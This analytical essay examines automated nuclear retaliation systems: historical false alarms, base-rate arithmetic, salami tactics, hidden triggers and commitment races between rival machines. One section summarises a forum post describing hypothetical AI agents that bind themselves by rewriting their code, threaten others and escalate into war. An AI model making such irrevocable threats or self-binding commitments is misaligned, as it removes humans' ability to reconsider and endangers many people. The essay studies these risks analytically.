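The most convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the signatures were unmistakably those of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The warning appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, explains that test data simulating an attack had entered the live system.

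Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a war, without the president on board. Officers knew that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, although the main display did not show this. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when the satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

The June 1980 alarms were less convincing. Early on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display also showed 200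 missiles, and soon afterwards another 220 that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three reasons:

- the sensors had detected nothing
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack
- different command posts were seeing different attacks

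The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent attack warnings in which the number of missiles was zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and showed no attack.

A programmer could turn all three of the officers' reasons into automatic checks, but somebody has to think of the right checks beforehand and make them work. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch this error. The error came back on 6 June, the program failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

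Official judgments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the data at every step. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of sending it to attack. Another GAO report from 1985 found that the false events continued even after the repairs.

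On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The Soviet Union had introduced the satellites to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. The system reported an American missile launch, then more, up to five in total. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over an American missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but near the equinox this angle lined up the satellite, the clouds and the sun.

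The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the target had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He was suspicious partly because the alert was so strong and clear. A group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the rules he was supposed to go by the computer. He also reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he took less than five minutes to judge the alarm false, and he reported this to his superiors. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and he had to wait until the missiles should have landed to find out whether he was right.

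The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. There were several layers of command above him, and the Soviet Union planned at the time to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before launching. But a machine programmed to launch whenever the satellite system reported an attack with high confidence would have launched that night. A machine programmed to wait for explosions would not have launched in any of these cases.

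In January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a Norwegian scientific rocket that they could not identify. As its stages separated, it seemed to be releasing several missiles. Blair (1997) writes that officers took about eight minutes to establish that it was heading out to sea, and did so just a few minutes before the procedural deadline for responding to an attack. By then the Russian president's "nuclear briefcase" had been switched on for emergency use for the first time.

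### Why most alarms would be false

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will mostly give false alarms. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 100 years. In 1,000 years it will give about 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones, so the chance that any particular alarm is real is

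0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = 9%.

A machine that launched on every alarm would start about ten wars by mistake for each real attack it answered. Detecting more real attacks would hardly help, since raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% raises the chance that an alarm is real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the system could give no more than one false alarm in about 9,000 years.

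These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The only hard evidence concerns errors that people caught. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. If a machine treated every such error as an attack, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real. A sensible designer would filter out most of these errors, and the system's danger would depend on the few that got through.

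### How many accidental launches can the builder accept?

The deterrence game's limits on failures of deterrence also apply to accidental launches. Suppose that without the machine, the defender would be certain to lose 10 in every period. Even a machine that deters perfectly is then worth using only if *q*, the chance of an accidental launch per period, is below 10% when the defender loses 100 in a war, or below 0.1% when it loses 10,000.

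The assumption that the loss is certain favors the machine, because few defenders face an adversary who would attack every year. If the adversary would attack only once in 1,000 years, the machine saves an average of 0.01 a year, and the limits become a thousand times stricter.

| What happens without the machine | Highest acceptable chance of accidental launch per year, if war costs 100 | The same, if war costs 10,000 |
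|---|---|---|
| A loss of 10 every year | 10% | 0.1% |
| A loss of 10 once in 1,000 years | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

A machine that launched on one false alarm a century would have a *q* of 1%, which is acceptable only in the top left-hand case. In that case, a machine with a *q* of 5% would halve the defender's expected loss, but the chance of at least one accidental nuclear war within ten years would be 40%.

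No government could show from experience that its machine met the stricter limits. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.1% a year, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without an accidental launch. It would have to rely instead on tests and engineers' arguments, which cover only failures that somebody has imagined.

### Extra sensors, more algorithms and switching on late

An obvious way to protect against false alarms is to require two sensors to agree. The American system combines satellites and radars because they detect different physical effects, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not cause one in a radar. The Soviet Union seems to have applied a similar idea after 1983. Forden and colleagues say it dedicated a satellite in a different orbit to watching the American missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always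 be free of reflections.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on the two failing independently. If each gives one half-hour false alarm a century, and these are independent, both will be wrong at the same time about once in 90 million years. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, both will be wrong about once in 1,000 years. This example also assumes one real attack every 1,000 years, so about half the alarms that both sensors confirm would be false.

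Warnings from several sensors can all be false for the same reason. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked, but the false attacks came from the computers and communications that handled their data. A launch computer at the end of that chain could have detected the error only if it had its own direct connection to the sensors. Shared software, power supplies or maintenance crews can cause the same kind of failure, and so can an enemy who feeds false data to several sensors at once.

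Requiring more agreement also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If two sensors each detect 99% of attacks, both will detect about 98%, and far fewer if the attack begins by destroying one of the sensors. Losing any one sensor can disable a system that needs them all to agree. The system could instead treat a lost sensor as evidence of attack, but then it may retaliate after a power cut.

Machine learning could reduce some false alarms. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Algorithms could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Agahi doubts that algorithms can determine whether a launch is a real threat, because this depends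 on the political and military context.

A designer might want several algorithms to agree before a launch, but algorithms trained on the same data will probably share some mistakes. Missile tests provide examples of single launches, but nobody has data from a real mass nuclear attack, so developers must simulate one from intelligence about the adversary's weapons. An error in that intelligence would affect every algorithm trained on the simulation. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one. If several models had the same narrow training, they might all agree on the wrong classification.

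Switching the machine on only during a crisis shortens the time in which an accident can happen. It also makes an alarm more likely to be real, because an attack is more likely during a crisis. If false alarms happen once a century on average, the chance of one during a two-week crisis is about 0.04%. If the chance of a real attack in those two weeks is 1%, an alarm has a 96% chance of being real.

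But crises also cause false alarms, because forces move, aircraft fly unusual routes and crews work without sleep. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, the figure falls to 72%, and the chance of an accidental launch rises to about 0.4%, above the limit of 0.1% for a war with a loss of 10,000. A machine that is normally off also gets little realistic testing, so problems may first appear during a crisis. Feaver notes that changes to nuclear command can have side effects that become clear only after thorough exercises.

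### People make mistakes too

People have a good record with false alarms, but it may be weaker evidence of their judgment than it seems, because no real nuclear attack has ever come. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record. Nobody knows whether the same people would have recognised a real attack in time. Hart and Goldwater raised this question about the crews of 1980, who were confused even after they had identified the error. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

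People were not always sceptical, either. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, of a night when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate, and did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.

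According to the Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape and too confident in human safeguards. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or worse. Strict control from above can also make things worse. Feaver describes how subordinates who find the rules too cumbersome invent ways around them that their superiors may not know about.

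People are useful in the decision mainly because their mistakes tend to differ from the computer's, as when Petrov doubted an alarm that had passed every automatic check. Greater accuracy can't be the reason to keep them, because a well-designed program might already be better at recognising a missile. People add less if they see only the computer's conclusion. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time, so its operators learn to trust it more than they should when it does report one.

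More time would help both people and machines. Falcone and colleagues favour a posture called "decide under attack", which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact, the strike would go ahead. During the delay, this is close to an automatic retaliation system with an override. It serves survival more than credibility, since a living president can always cancel the strike. Falcone and colleagues admit that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly enough to provoke the order, then cut communications so that nobody could withdraw it.

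### Fail-safe reviews

Some arms control organisations want governments to look for such weaknesses systematically. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent reviews of how its weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment is central to decisions. The article warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. Even where a person still gives the final order, that person may depend on an AI-generated assessment or have no time to question it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational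 safeguards.

A fully automatic commitment would be hard to review in this way because it has no obvious safe state, and neither does the tamper-proof launch hardware needed to make it irrevocable. Engineers usually design a dangerous machine to stop when it detects a fault, but a retaliation system that did so would also give the adversary a reason to cause the fault.

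## How could an adversary work around a fixed trigger?

An adversary that knows what will set off an automatic system can do anything short of that. It can use salami tactics, taking a prize in steps that are each too small to justify or trigger the threatened response. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s. The political scientist Richard Maass (2021) recounts in *Salami Tactics* that the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice ever larger pieces off their own party.

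An adversary can work around a commitment through a series of small intrusions. Schelling illustrates this with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. Every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, since no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, but an adversary can find out by probing. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, calls this a mistake if it meets resistance, and otherwise carries on until the intrusion has become normal.

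### Land grabs since 1918

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Dan Altman, 2018) compares the ways states take things from each other to the ways an armed robber can take a wallet from a man holding it. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Grabbing the wallet does not require a credible threat, although one helps the robber keep it.

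Altman counted 112 land grabs of this kind between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018). Maass cites his finding that states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threats. Altman's dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. His *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) adds that challengers increasingly choose small places with few people and no garrison. Some seizures are still large. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, but suffered only one casualty, according to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring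 Faits Accomplis*.

Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third party has fired a shot to defend the victim in the past century, so an ally's promise to fight over a nearly empty island is hard to believe. Islands are a good case for automation because a machine might make that promise believable. But if machines had guarded all those islands and deterred nine seizures in ten, there would have been three or four wars instead of one, because each remaining seizure would have triggered a fight.

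Challengers sometimes misjudge what they can get away with. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the New Books Network's page on the book (2026), Altman shows that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

### A prize cut into ten slices

In the deterrence game, the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 100 in a war. Suppose the challenger takes the prize in ten slices worth 1 each. After every seizure, a human defender can accept a loss of 1 or fight and lose 100, so the defender gives up all ten slices. Foreseeing the later seizures doesn't change this, because the whole prize is worth only a tenth of what the defender would lose in a war.

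Looking ahead does matter if the defender has a cheaper response. In Maass's model, a defender accepts a seizure when

*r* > *v* × (*i* + *x*),

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the chance that this reverses the seizure, *i* the loss so far and *x* the further losses it expects. Say that retaliation costs 3 and works half the time. A defender that expects to lose all ten slices compares 3 with 5 and retaliates. If the challenger persuades it that the first slice is also the last, it compares 3 with 0.5 and does nothing. States that use salami tactics therefore have good reason to insist that their aims are limited, as Hitler did when he justified the annexation of Austria by national self-determination.

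A machine set to fire when the total loss reaches five slices does better than the human defender, because the challenger takes four slices and stops, and the defender keeps six. But the machine is now one slice away from firing, so a border incident that its sensors misclassify as a seizure will start the war, whereas the same incident would have done nothing when the count was zero. If the programmers reset the count every year to avoid this, the challenger can take four slices a year and will have the whole prize in the third year.

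Setting the machine to fire at the first slice protects the other four, but it makes every border incident dangerous from the start. If war is 100 times as bad as losing one slice, the stricter setting is worth having only if it adds less than about four percentage points to the chance of an accidental war. If war is 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points.

Under both settings, the adversary faces a threatened loss of 100 for taking a slice worth 1. A guaranteed penalty of 2 would deter just as well and do far less damage after a mistake. Maass similarly recommends that human defenders rely less on threats of war and more on fortifying likely targets and on varied, milder punishments. But a leader would often be willing to impose a mild punishment anyway, so there is less need for a machine to make the threat credible.

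### Enforcement without judgement

Salami tactics work partly because the victim has to make the next dangerous move. Once the challenger's troops are in place, "the former defender is now the potential challenger", as the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing put it in a passage Maass quotes. An automatic response returns the decision to the side that wants to change things, because crossing the line then means choosing war.

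A machine would also enforce the line consistently. People get used to each new position and judge the next step from there, but a computer would compare the hundredth patrol with the original line, as it did the first.

The computer can't evaluate acts its programmers did not foresee. Schelling wrote that an American commitment was less a policy than a prediction, since there are too many contingencies to work out in advance. In October 1962 Washington had probably made no plans for a Chinese attempt to destroy the Indian army, but turned out to have an implicit policy of helping India. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea. A computer programmed to defend that perimeter would have done nothing when North Korea invaded the South a few months later, but the United States went to war to defend it.

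Some acts are also hard for a trigger to detect because they develop gradually. An invasion is sudden and easy to identify, but a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. *Credible Commitments* describes a hypothetical, gradual Soviet takeover of West Berlin. A Soviet division arrives to keep things calm after some border clashes, then the access corridor closes, and then East Germany offers to supply the city itself. Each step has an innocent explanation, and after each one it is unclear whether an invasion has begun. A programmer who anticipated this sequence could write a rule against it, but the adversary would then look for another.

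Schelling uses a case from June 1945 to show how steady pressure can get around a commitment. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy, which France hoped to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt by their allies to remove them as hostile. President Truman got them out without using the force they had prepared for, by stopping supplies to the French army until it left.

### Published, secret and random triggers

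Hiding a trigger makes it harder to work around, but also makes the adversary more likely to cross it by mistake.

| Trigger | What an adversary learns by probing | Risk of crossing it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Published | How well the sensors enforce a rule it already knows | Low if the rule is clear |
| Secret but fixed | That each step so far is probably safe to repeat | High if it guesses wrong |
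| Random, with a new draw at every step | Very little from any one step | Some at every step, including accidental ones |

If the published limit is a loss of 5, the challenger takes four slices. Keeping the limit secret may protect those four as well. A challenger that thinks any of the ten slices is equally likely to be the trigger faces a 10% chance of war on the first, which is far too much risk for a gain of 1. But if it believes the limit is 5 when it is really 3, it will set out to take four slices and start a war with the third.

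Leaders often keep their red lines vague. Vladimir Putin once threatened a harsh response to anyone who crossed a Russian red line and said he would decide case by case where the line was, as GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* reported. Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, notes that the ambiguity of Russia's nuclear red lines spreads fear. It also leaves Putin free to decide afterwards that nobody has crossed one. A machine with a secret trigger also keeps the line ambiguous, but its owner can't decide afterwards that nobody has crossed it.

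Schelling suggested that a state without reliable trip-wires might do nearly as well in the long run by placing an occasional booby trap at random. In the example, a 1% chance of war at each slice is just enough to deter the challenger. This random trigger is a hundred times less likely to start a war over a border incident than a machine that always fires at the first slice. With ten such incidents a year, the chance of war would still be almost 10% every year.

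Probing also reveals little about whether a random trigger exists at all. A challenger that starts out thinking the machine is as likely to be fake as real should still put the chance that it is real at 38% after 50 unanswered probes. This helps the defender less than it seems to, because the challenger's doubt halved the 1% risk per slice to 0.5% from the start, so the machine would have had to fire at 2% of slices to deter it.

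### Changing the rule

A list of forbidden acts goes out of date as adversaries find new methods, so the owner needs some way to update it. But an owner who can update the list can also change it to avoid a war.

One solution is to delay every change until 30 days after the owner enters it, so that a leader facing an invasion cannot rewrite the rule in time. The delay is less useful against an adversary that takes a little territory every two months, because the owner has time to raise the limit before the machine fires, and the adversary can press the owner to do so. The delay would also leave a dangerous programming error in place for 30 days after somebody found it.

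Another option is to let the owner add forbidden acts but never remove any. This prevents the owner from backing out by deleting an act from the list, but it makes every drafting mistake permanent. The adversary also needs notice of each addition, or it may start a war by doing something that was allowed the week before. After each update, the adversary must verify again that the code is what the owner claims, which is already difficult the first time. If the system uses a learned model, retraining could also change the trigger unintentionally.

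### Blinding the system and framing an adversary

An adversary that cannot stay under the trigger may first try to blind the system. If the system treats lost sensors as an attack, its designers have to decide how much sensor loss counts. A fault might take one radar down for ten minutes, and if the rule allows for such faults, an adversary can use salami tactics here too by keeping its interference within that allowance.

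A terrorist group, a rival of both states, or an ally that wants its protector in the war could gain by staging the trigger condition so that the machine fires. The threat does not deter them, because the retaliation falls on another country. If the rule is published, they can more easily work out what to imitate. Like false alarms, staged attacks also make restraint less safe for the main adversary, which may be punished for something it did not do. The remedy is to establish who was responsible before responding, but this takes time and judgement, and false attribution is a particular danger in cyberspace.

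The person who sets off the trigger may even belong to the adversary's own army. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that many attempts to seize territory since 1945 stem from officers' career incentives, and that those responsible often care most about being seen to seize it. Like the rogue commander in *Dr. Strangelove*, such an officer may ignore a threat that deters his government. A machine with no override would fire before the government could disown him and withdraw the troops, whereas a human defender could wait for it to do so.

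### Lines that people hold

Adversaries also probe lines held by people. Altman doubts that clear declarations are enough to prevent faits accomplis, and thinks the best tool is often a tripwire of soldiers, whose deaths would draw their country into the fighting. He cites West Berlin, where the Western garrisons were far too small to stop the Soviet army.

The Soviet Union tested that tripwire repeatedly. In 1948 it closed the land routes to the city without attacking anyone. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), Altman's study of the crisis, describes states in such contests as working around each other's red lines and applying pressure without unambiguously using force. The Western powers flew in supplies, so the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down aircraft to make the blockade work, and it lifted the blockade in 1949. It tested the tripwire again in 1958 and 1961. The United States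 did not use force when the Berlin Wall went up that year, and Schelling thought it lost something by not acting, because people had expected it to.

The garrisons did not prevent probing or stop every slice, but West Berlin never fell. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND memorandum, Brodie took the blockade and the two later probes as evidence that the Soviet Union was reluctant to push too hard. A machine guarding the city in 1948 would have had to either treat the closed roads as an attack, which meant war, or ignore them, unless a programmer had thought of an airlift beforehand.

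## What happens when both sides commit through machines?

In the deterrence game, only one side had a machine. If both sides can build one, each may commit to a demand that the other has committed to refuse.

### Chicken with two machines

Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same uninhabited island. Each can either hold back or commit by switching on a system that will start a war unless the other gives up its claim. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

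| | B holds back | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A commits | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

The first side to commit wins, provided the other side sees it commit. If B knows that A's system is on, B can hold back and lose 10 or commit and lose 100, so it holds back. A then gains 10, which makes going first worth 20 more than going second. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that refusing to play has the same effect as swerving, so a state can't avoid the contest by ignoring it.

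Now suppose that neither side can see what the other has done. Let *p* be the chance that B commits. A can then expect

- 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* if it commits
- −10 × *p* if it holds back.

These are equal when *p* is 10%. The game looks the same from B's side, so in one equilibrium each state commits with probability 10%. Both hold back 81% of the time, one of them wins 18% of the time, and they collide 1% of the time. Each gets −1 on average. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 0, but a state sure that the other will hold back would rather commit and gain 10.

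A worse war makes collisions rarer in this equilibrium. If war means a loss of 1,000 for each side, each commits 1% of the time and they collide once in 10,000 times. But this depends on each side judging the other correctly. Suppose war means a loss of 100 instead, and a state thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing. It expects to gain 4.5 by committing and to lose 0.5 by holding back, so it commits. If both states underestimate each other in this way, they are certain to collide.

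### When the news arrives too late

Committing first helps only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own. A government might switch on an automatic system in minutes, but its adversary might not learn of it for days. If the adversary commits during that time, it does so without knowing about the first system, just as if both had committed at once.

Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days. Each side plans to commit at a random moment, unless it first learns that the other has committed. If the news takes one day to arrive, both will commit 6.6% of the time, and if it takes three days, 19%.

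Either side can do better by committing at the start. If B keeps to its random date and news of A's commitment takes a day to reach B, A's expected result rises from −6.6 to +6.3, because B has only a one-in-thirty chance of committing before it hears. But B can work this out too, and if both commit at the start, they are certain to collide.

An announcement shortens the delay only if the other side believes it. By the same arithmetic, a state still does best to commit if it thinks the chance that its rival has really committed is below 10% and expects a bluffing rival to back down.

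### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described this pressure to move early in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on an online forum for AI safety research. The post is about future AI agents, not weapons. Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each gains by committing before the others, which means committing before it knows much about them. The order depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time.

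In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, this difference leads to all-out war.

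Two reasonable standards for dividing a resource can clash. Suppose two countries, A and B, are dividing 100 square kilometres of fishing grounds. A's fleet could use all 100, but B's could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each country 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could use. If A's machine enforces the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and B's enforces the Nash division, both claim the same 17 or so square kilometres, and each treats the other as the aggressor.

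One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early leaves less time to think. Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people can't bind themselves at will, but an AI could by altering its code, and that an AI might care less about its reputation. Others argue that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to stay out of such a race. Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

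Governments are less exposed to this risk than these imagined agents because they deal with the same rivals for decades, and most of their commitments depend on people who can reconsider. A state that commits through a machine gives up that chance to reconsider, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the need for credibility increases the incentive to do so.

### Conditional commitments and compatible triggers

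A conditional commitment depends on what the other side does or has committed to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls such commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones but potentially much more powerful. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate lets the other side gain by defecting, but a promise to cooperate only if the other side does can sustain cooperation.

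In the island dispute, a program equilibrium could use the rule "hold back if the other side's system follows this rule too, and otherwise commit". The rule fails if one side has already committed unconditionally, because the other side's system then commits too, and the result is war instead of a loss of 10.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code for this purpose may be impractical, and that the two sides may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

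A simpler approach is to make the triggers compatible, so that both states can obey both systems' rules at the same time. Systems that respond only to nuclear explosions on their owner's soil are compatible, although a false launch by one would set off the other. Rival claims to the same island would make the systems guarding it incompatible. Each side also needs to know where the other's line runs and how its sensors will classify a fishing boat or a coastguard patrol. Altman finds that most land grabs target grey areas, which suggests that the lines are least likely to match in the places where states most want to commit.

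An existing division can help states commit to compatible demands. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a surplus. If they commit to incompatible demands, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division that did not cause a conflict. When the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half the surplus in almost every period. This is much more encouraging for disputes over fish quotas, where a conflict might lose one year's catch, than for nuclear threats, where the states may not get to bargain again.

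### An agreed way to stand down

The two sides could also agree beforehand on what their systems will do if both sides turn out to have committed. For example, both systems might switch off and the two sides return to sharing the island. But making a collision less dangerous also makes committing more attractive.

If the procedure fails to stop the war 20% of the time, each side loses an average of 20 in a collision instead of 100. When the game is solved again with that figure, each side commits 50% of the time, so they collide 25% of the time. War follows 20% of those collisions, which makes the chance of war 5%, compared with 1% without any procedure.

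| Chance that the stand-down fails | How often each side commits | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no procedure) | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The stand-down procedure makes war less likely only if it works more than 99% of the time. Real governments may not adjust their behaviour this precisely, but a procedure that both sides half trust could easily be worse than having none.

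Some computer scientists have looked for agreements that avoid this effect. Such an agreement, called a "safe Pareto improvement", changes a game so that every player does at least as well as before, whichever outcome they would have reached. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) illustrates the idea with two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If both claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

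The countries play a "token game" instead of acting directly. Each writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they turn over the papers together. They have promised to translate each result into a particular action, sometimes by lottery. Every payoff becomes 0.6 times the original plus 2, so 2 becomes 3.2, 5 stays 5, 0 becomes 2, and −10 becomes −4. (The paper prints −5.5 instead of −4, which does not fit its formula.) Because the incentives have the same structure, the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and neither ever does worse than in the original game.

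This works because the seaway dispute has a gain to share. If one country claims the whole seaway with its navy and the other claims it by announcement, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is more than any division of the disputed part gives. A lottery over who gets the 8 makes the improvement possible. In the island dispute, every peaceful outcome adds up to 0, so no token game can produce an improvement unless somebody brings in more resources. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers some ways of doing this, including payments between the players and insurance-like contracts with outsiders.

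The countries must also keep their promises. If both write "navy", they could get a payoff of −4 by tossing a coin to choose between joint control and a real naval war. An outsider could check afterwards whether they had followed the result, and in many disputes a cheater could face penalties in court or damage to its reputation. But few governments would fight a war because a coin came up tails. A machine would if nobody could stop it, so the countries would be back to the original problem of proving that nobody could stop the machine.

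Programs that read each other's code could renegotiate if their demands are incompatible. But they would have to agree on how to renegotiate, which may be as hard as agreeing on the island. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single outcome. Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees each player at least the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the island dispute, that payoff is −10, the same as for giving way. This is far better than −100, but it leaves a state little reason to concede, because it can lose no more by committing.

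A simpler proposal is a waiting period. A commitment would become binding only after, say, a week, and the side that made it could withdraw it until then. If news of a commitment reaches the other side before the week is up, the two sides can no longer bind themselves to conflicting commitments unknowingly. Both may still refuse to withdraw, so they also need a rule for which side gives way.

| Way out | What each side must be able to see |
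|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | The rule the other system will actually follow, before choosing its own |
| Compatible triggers | Where the other side's line runs and how its sensors classify borderline acts |
| Waiting period | Every pending commitment, and that the other side has no quicker way to commit |
| Stand-down procedure | That the other system will obey the result, including when its owner loses |

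### The railway timetables of 1914

The usual historical example of colliding commitments is the outbreak of the First World War. Every continental army had a mobilisation plan for calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. The National Archives in London explains that each unit had to be ready at a fixed hour to board a particular train, and that speed seemed decisive because whoever finished first could strike first. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told his government on 31 July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every day it delayed. Van Evera (1984) describes a growing belief before the war that attackers would have the advantage, although machine guns and barbed wire increasingly favoured defenders.

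The plans also depended on each other. France and Russia had agreed to mobilise if Germany, Austria-Hungary or Italy did. Germany's Schlieffen Plan relied on Russia mobilising slowly, so that most of the German army could defeat France before turning east. Once Russia began to mobilise, every day Germany waited made its plan less likely to work.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). In *War by Time-Table*, Taylor also wrote that in 1914 "the deterrent failed to deter", and suggested that readers in the nuclear age might find a moral in this.

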